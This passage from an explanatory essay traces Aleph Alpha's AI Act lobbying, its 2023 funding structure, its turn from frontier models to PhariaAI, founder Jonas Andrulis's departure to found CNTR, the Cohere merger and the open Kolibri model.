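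The figure probably understates Aleph Alpha's lobbying. Eschmann and Lange warn that organisations report their own spending and that some entries are implausibly low. The register covers only lobbying at federal level, so it excludes work in Brussels, and Aleph Alpha also belonged to two trade associations with their own lobbyists. But a small budget doesn't show that the company had little influence, because a founder whom the chancellor wants to meet doesn't need an expensive agency.

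Ministers had their own reasons to meet Andrulis. In an internal memo of April 2023, before the first of the 12 meetings, economy ministry officials recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media interest. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say what each meeting was about. When Aleph Alpha first registered as a lobbyist in August 2023, it listed support for start-ups as well as the AI Act among its subjects (Lobbyregister, 2023).

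The timing is consistent with the charge that Aleph Alpha swayed the German government. The company argued against regulating models, its founder met the ministers, and Germany then adopted the same position. But France had its own company to protect, Mistral, whose lobbyist Cédric O had been a minister under President Macron. The large American companies were also pressing for the same result, and Italy joined although neither start-up was Italian. A German government that wanted a national AI industry might have taken this position without any advice from Aleph Alpha. Comparing drafts of the German position from before and after the meetings could show whether the company influenced it, particularly if the later drafts contained wording from the lobby papers, but Corporate Europe Observatory presents no such comparison.

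Its article also includes no reply from the company or the ministers to the accusation that lobbyists had captured the process. It quotes Andrulis as saying that "a lot of work" had led to significant improvements at the end, but he did not say whose work. In its register entry, Aleph Alpha said it lobbied to convey the view of practitioners. On the available evidence, the company probably strengthened the government's position and gave it a German example to point to, but it is unclear whether the company changed that position.

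### Later verdicts and the code of practice

Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed the agreement "moderately" on 12 December, before the full text was available. It approved of the flexible approach to new technology but repeated Andrulis's complaint about undefined legal terms. On 24 January 2024, Andrulis told Bloomberg that the Act might divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance. Six days later, Clark (2024) reported in *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* that Andrulis considered earlier drafts "much worse" but still expected hefty costs.

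By then some member states were hesitating over the final vote. The KI Bundesverband (2024), one of Aleph Alpha's two trade associations, criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that the Act's collapse could do more damage. With European elections approaching, a collapse might leave companies unsure for months what they could put on the market.

Andrulis reasoned in the same way when Germany's prospective coalition discussed loosening the Act in March 2025. He told Sifted that plenty of small things could be better and that he always welcomed less complexity, but he worried that a revision would take time and create new uncertainty. He said companies had to expand their AI business now and "cannot wait for a better environment". He had objected to uncertainty from the beginning, and by 2025 that objection had become an argument for leaving an imperfect law alone. The founder of the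 software company Choco said in the same article that the Act "has to go".

In July 2025 Aleph Alpha told the Commission that it would sign the code of practice, the EU's voluntary guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that it would sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. It left that chapter out because the chapter is for developers of the most powerful models, and Aleph Alpha had by then turned to business software, including adapting other companies' models. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also joined the code, while Meta chose to comply in its own way.

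The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Member states mainly supervise applications, and the German cabinet approved a bill for that supervision on 11 February 2026, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens AI Act* (2026). The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026) shows that the company declared lobbying spending of between 50,001 and 60,000 euros for 2025. In July 2026 it was still asking for an implementation with little bureaucracy and the same rules across Europe, but Andrulis was no longer among its registered lobbyists.

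## The 2023 funding round, the 2024 change of strategy and his departure

Aleph Alpha (2023) announced on 6 November that it had raised more than 500 million US dollars. Ipai, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn, led the round with Bosch Ventures and the companies of the Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland. SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Burda also took part. Economy Minister Robert Habeck stood beside Andrulis at the announcement. Six months earlier, Andrulis had told the Bundestag that his company had 28 million euros. The new money seemed to close part of the funding gap he had complained about.

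### What the 500 million consisted of

Only about a quarter of the money from the 2023 round was equity, which a start-up can largely spend as it sees fit. Bergen (2024) reported in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bloomberg, September 2024) that 300 million euros was a research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, spread over ten years, 110 million was equity, and the rest was revenue guarantees from the investors. The round's 500 million dollars was worth about 467 million euros at the exchange rate of the day, so the guarantees came to some 57 million.

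According to Bergen, the company confirmed its unusual financing only well after the announcement. Its press release mentioned a "substantial investment in applied research by Ipai" and licences bought in advance by members of the consortium. But it gave no amounts and called the whole sum a Series B round, a term that normally means a sale of shares. Some outsiders asked whether Aleph Alpha was inflating its size, especially as it never disclosed a valuation. Andre Retterath, who chaired the board, replied that the structure made a valuation hard to calculate, and called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI.

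Confusion over the company's funding lasted into 2026. In April, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026) put the total at about 520 million dollars. Five months later, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gave about 126 million in venture funding, a figure that evidently leaves out the grant.

Retterath had a point, since companies don't give up shares for a grant. But the deal did little to help Aleph Alpha compete with OpenAI. The grant was 30 million euros a year, and the equity investment was just over half a per cent of the 20 billion that Andrulis had attributed to OpenAI in May.

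Andrulis may have been able to raise more. People familiar with the plans told Bergen that the company turned down an offer from the American chipmaker Intel. Andrulis declined to comment on the offer, but said he preferred investors who did not oblige him to buy computing resources from them and who imposed no "strategic limitations". This preference was consistent with his argument about dependence. The round also tied the company's research to the Schwarz Group, which two years later supplied one of the managers who replaced him.

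### Public-sector customers and revenue

In September 2024 Andrulis told Bergen that Aleph Alpha had "30 to 40" customers and did 90 to 95 per cent of its business in Germany. That July the company had announced that government employees in its home state, Baden-Württemberg, would soon use its software to manage files, search documents and write emails. A year later, according to Aleph Alpha (2025), it also had framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and with BWI, which runs IT for the German armed forces. These contracts fit his earlier remark that governments cared about a European supplier and many companies did not.

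In 2023 the company took in a little under one million euros, far below its target. Bloomberg saw documents that put the target at 5.9 million, while Sifted reported 5.5 million. Andrulis told the Sifted Summit in October 2024 that he considered 2023 "almost pre-revenue", because he had spent the year raising money and had no multi-year contracts.

The company promised investors 20 million euros in revenue for 2024 and 70 million for 2025. Two people familiar with the finances told Bergen that annual recurring revenue had reached about 20 million by September. That is the yearly value of current contracts, so revenue for the calendar year could still be much lower. A spokesperson expected a "solid double-digit million figure", and Andrulis said he was on track to beat his targets. Some of this income probably came from the investors' own purchase guarantees, which makes it a poor measure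 of demand from other customers.

### From Luminous to PhariaAI

Around the beginning of September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform the models of companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Its main product was now PhariaAI, which it called an operating system for generative AI. Companies and authorities use PhariaAI to build and run chatbots and other tools on a model of their choice, either Aleph Alpha's or someone else's. They also decide where the software runs and what data it may use. Baden-Württemberg's administration used Aleph Alpha's model for one part of its system and a Mistral model for another.

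Aleph Alpha still trained models in 2024, but smaller ones, so Hemmadi's claim that it "got out of the foundation model business" that year goes too far. Aleph Alpha's *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM* presented two models with 7 billion parameters each, a tenth the size of the largest Luminous model. The company had trained them from scratch on seven languages and compared them only with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

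"Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen, adding that it did not justify the investment. In February 2023 he had told Sifted that many strong companies did not want to depend on Microsoft or Google. The two statements are compatible, because a machine builder may well prefer a European supplier but refuse to pay enough to cover the cost of training a leading model.

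At the Sifted Summit, he said that the technology giants do not need a return on their models, because they use them to strengthen businesses they already have. A cloud provider, for example, can sell a model below cost if it attracts customers who then rent servers, while a company that sells only models has no other source of income.

"The world changed," he told Bergen, citing the field's consolidation and the expensive contest for computing power. But he had described both to the Bundestag in May 2023, when he also predicted that any single sovereign model would soon be out of date. His conclusion had changed more than the facts had. In 2023 he wanted German demand to support a European model maker near the top, but by 2024 he no longer thought that was a workable business.

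He also doubted that Mistral would succeed. If it raised a billion euros before it found a business model, he warned, its investors' liquidation preferences would make for "a pretty steep uphill battle". Such preferences give investors their money back first when a company is sold, so founders and staff may get nothing from a modest sale. Mistral has since done much better than he feared. In September 2026 it announced that it had raised another three billion euros at a valuation of 21 billion, according to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. The valuation shows that investors were still willing to pay for a European model maker, though it doesn't prove that Mistral will make a profit.

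### Insiders' explanations

Mistral faced the same American giants as Aleph Alpha, so the market cannot be the whole explanation. People close to Aleph Alpha told Bergen that slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion had also held it back. Managers argued over whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad or accept Intel's money. The insiders said investors considered looking for a new chief executive but settled on hiring a chief operating officer. Retterath denied that the directors had considered replacing Andrulis.

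Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have held grudges. Their account of the sales strategy is the easiest to check. Two former employees said that Andrulis concentrated on German businesses and authorities although colleagues wanted to expand internationally. His own figure of 90 to 95 per cent confirms this, and he defended the focus by saying "we cannot disappoint our German partners". The market researcher IDC expected German-speaking countries to account for less than a third of European spending on computing and software. Meanwhile, Luminous received no notable updates, and Mistral released one model after another.

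Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months as a vice president at Aleph Alpha, blamed the customers as well, saying many German businesses were reluctant to take risks or decide quickly. If he was right, the home market where Andrulis had his political support was also a bad place to grow fast. Andrulis conceded that "as a founder, of course" he thought the company should be moving faster, but said it was a step ahead of its rivals in building a business model.

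Ludwig Ensthaler, an early investor, said Aleph Alpha became a national champion because the attention of investors and governments "needed a target" after ChatGPT. The company had about 60 employees when the newspaper Handelsblatt wrote on its cover that all of Europe should hope for Andrulis's success, and Ensthaler wondered whether it was a joke.

### Sovereignty as control

The new product needed a different idea of sovereignty, because an authority that runs PhariaAI on somebody else's model does not own a European alternative to GPT-4. The wording changed accordingly:

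| Date | Source of the definition | What sovereignty required |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Andrulis | A say in a model's values and control over the income |
| May 2023 | Andrulis | Operational independence, Europe's own values and the income |
| January 2025 | Andrulis | Open-source integration, transparency and trustworthiness |
| September 2025 | Aleph Alpha and Roland Berger | Trust by design, control over data and infrastructure, tuning to the customer's field, and modular integration with older systems |

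The January 2025 statement comes from Aleph Alpha's announcement of a new model architecture, in which Andrulis spoke of the sovereignty of "countries and companies around the world". The last definition comes from Roland Berger's *AI sovereignty* (2025), a study the consultancy wrote with Aleph Alpha while Andrulis was still co-chief executive.

An American or Chinese open-weight model can meet most of the 2025 requirements. A car maker can run it in its own data centre, train it further on its own documents, connect it to its old software and replace it when a better one appears. Trust by design is harder to meet, because the car maker cannot inspect training data that the developer keeps secret. But a European developer can keep its data secret too, so this is a reason to demand open training data rather than a European model.

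The requirements no longer include income for European model makers. The study criticizes Europe for developing only three major AI models in 2024, against 40 in the United States and 15 in China, but its recommendations to industry don't include buying a European model. It advises companies to avoid being locked in to one vendor, which is good advice for a car maker and also suits a company that sells software for switching between models.

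Others still held the older view. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, Jörg Bienert of the German AI association argued that whoever controls the foundation models "controls a central part of future digital value creation". He was presenting Soofi S, an open model that a consortium had trained mainly on English and German. Governments also cared where their suppliers came from. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, planned a framework agreement with France, Mistral and SAP, and left it open to other European providers. SAP was an investor in Aleph Alpha.

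### How he left Aleph Alpha

On 24 July 2025 the company appointed Reto Spörri as co-chief executive alongside Andrulis. Spörri had run Lidl's online business and sat on the divisional board of Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division. Ilhan Scheer joined from the consultancy Accenture as chief growth officer. Andrulis called it "the beginning of a new chapter". He was due to present the company's plans at a Strategy Day on 9 September, but the company postponed the event and then dropped it.

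In October Aleph Alpha announced that Andrulis would become chairman of the board and that Spörri and Scheer would take over all operations. The company said he would continue to support the team "with full energy", but the announcement included no statement from him. heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* cited a Handelsblatt report that the Schwarz Group was still paying Spörri on top of his salary. Handelsblatt also put Aleph Alpha's latest valuation at about half a billion euros, compared with almost twelve billion for Mistral.

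He gave up the chairmanship as well. Eurofound's *Aleph Alpha, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) records that on 8 January the company announced plans to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, and that Andrulis would not take up his planned role on the advisory board. The circumstances suggest that the Schwarz Group had taken charge, but they do not prove that it forced him out. After two years of missed expectations and a change of strategy, other shareholders may have wanted new managers too.

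### CNTR and the case for human judgement

A week later Andrulis spoke at the DLD conference in Munich. According to the organiser's summary, he argued that AI was moving beyond the race for ever-larger language models and becoming a question of ecosystems, reliability and human collaboration. In February he founded a company in Frankfurt based on this idea. Its only investor was Roland Berger, the consultancy that had written the sovereignty study with Aleph Alpha. Roland Berger's global managing partner, Stefan Schaible, also became the new company's chief operating officer.

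According to Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis introduces CNTR and appoints former Apple researcher as CTO* (2026), CNTR's name refers to "centaur chess", in which people and computers play as a team. Andrulis said that most AI systems "are built to replace human labor" and reduce people to temporary gap-fillers. He considered this a dead end for the technology and a danger to companies, which put their teams and culture at risk.

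Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US* reported that CNTR's agents can ask people clarifying questions, which the company says helps prevent invented answers. Suppose an agent is ordering a replacement part for a pump and finds two part numbers in the files. It could ask the engineer who maintains the pump, who may know that one of them never fitted. Much of what the engineer knows has never been written down, so a larger model would not necessarily know it either. But the agent won't ask if it fails to notice that it is unsure and confidently picks the wrong number.

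Chess is an awkward example for his argument. Human-computer teams once beat computers playing alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Industrial work may be different because the goal is less clear and important facts are missing from the data. Whether it stays different depends on how many of those facts companies eventually record. The launch announcement contains no test results that would help to judge this.

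The idea was not new to Andrulis, who had worked on human-in-the-loop training at Pallas Ludens and told the Bundestag in 2023 that the human remained the "orchestrator". His view of the model had changed more. His biography for a conference in June 2026 promised customers a foundation that would not become obsolete "with the next model update", which implies that they can replace the underlying model. The launch announcement did not mention sovereignty.

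### The merger with Cohere

Andrulis's successors negotiated the sale of much of what he had built. The buyer, Cohere, is a Toronto company founded in 2019 that also develops language models for businesses and governments. It announced on 24 April 2026 that it planned to combine with Aleph Alpha, and the two companies signed an agreement on 16 September. Riehl reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg will become a research centre. Scheer will be chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, who founded Aleph Alpha with Andrulis, will be chief research officer. The deal still needed regulators' approval in September, and no report of its completion had appeared by early December.

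Cohere will be in control after what the companies call a merger, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, will lead the combined company. Hemmadi cited a Handelsblatt report that Cohere's shareholders would receive 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's 10 per cent. Cohere said it would remain Canadian-owned. At the reported value of about 20 billion dollars, the Aleph Alpha shareholders' stake would be worth about two billion, more than three times the valuation that Handelsblatt had given for Aleph Alpha in October 2025.

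Canada then strengthened its position. Dina reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026) that the Canadian government would invest up to 1.14 billion dollars in Cohere's new funding round, nearly twice the 600 million the Schwarz Group had committed as lead investor. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Cohere planned to keep its headquarters in Canada. Germany's response has so far been modest. In late November the federal government confirmed that it would take a symbolic stake of one euro and was considering a larger one (dpa-AFX, *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, 2026). One euro buys no economic influence, so the stake would matter only if it came with special rights.

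The merger is a setback for the goals Andrulis described to the Bundestag in 2023. He wanted Europe to have control and keep the income, but most of both will now go to Canada. The merger looks better by the 2025 definition. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) says the combined company will offer its software on STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud, so German customers could keep their data in Germany.

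Scheer defended the deal on different grounds from those Andrulis had used. He described it as a counterweight for organisations that refuse to leave control of their AI "to a single provider or jurisdiction". In June, Cohere similarly argued that not every country would have each layer of the technology at home and that countries needed several partners instead (Fortune, 2026). Relying on several partners is a sensible way to spread risk, particularly for a country that cannot afford the whole chain from chips to software. But it means giving up the claim that Europe must own a leading model maker, and Mistral's latest funding suggests that this was unnecessary.

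### Kolibri

On 3 October 2026, before the merger closed, Aleph Alpha released a language model called Kolibri. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) explains that the company trained the model from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, and that anyone may download, change and sell it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion of them for each token. Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026) explains that each expert layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and that a router sends each token to the six that suit it best. One further expert processes every token. The model therefore needs a lot of memory but little computation, and it runs on a single B200, one of Nvidia's large AI chips. Its vocabulary splits German text into 11 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5's does, so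 German takes fewer steps to process.

Aleph Alpha trained it on 20 trillion tokens, 34 times as many as luminous-supreme. By the usual estimate, counting only the parameters in use, this first stage of training took:

6 × (3.46 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is only 1.7 times luminous-supreme's training compute and about 4 per cent of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. So a European company can still build a useful model while spending far less than OpenAI. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) concluded that the model was not the best open-weight reasoning model and that its strengths were German, compliance with European law and efficiency.

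In 2024 Andrulis called a European model insufficient as a business, and Kolibri does not refute him, since his successors are giving it away. It does fulfil a promise the company made under him. In the press release on the 2023 funding round, the company said it was committed to "sharing innovation through open source", and Dingemanse recalled that this prompted the European Open Source AI Index to look for Luminous, without success. Anyone can now download Kolibri, and German authorities can keep running it whoever ends up controlling Cohere, though they have no guarantee of getting the next version.
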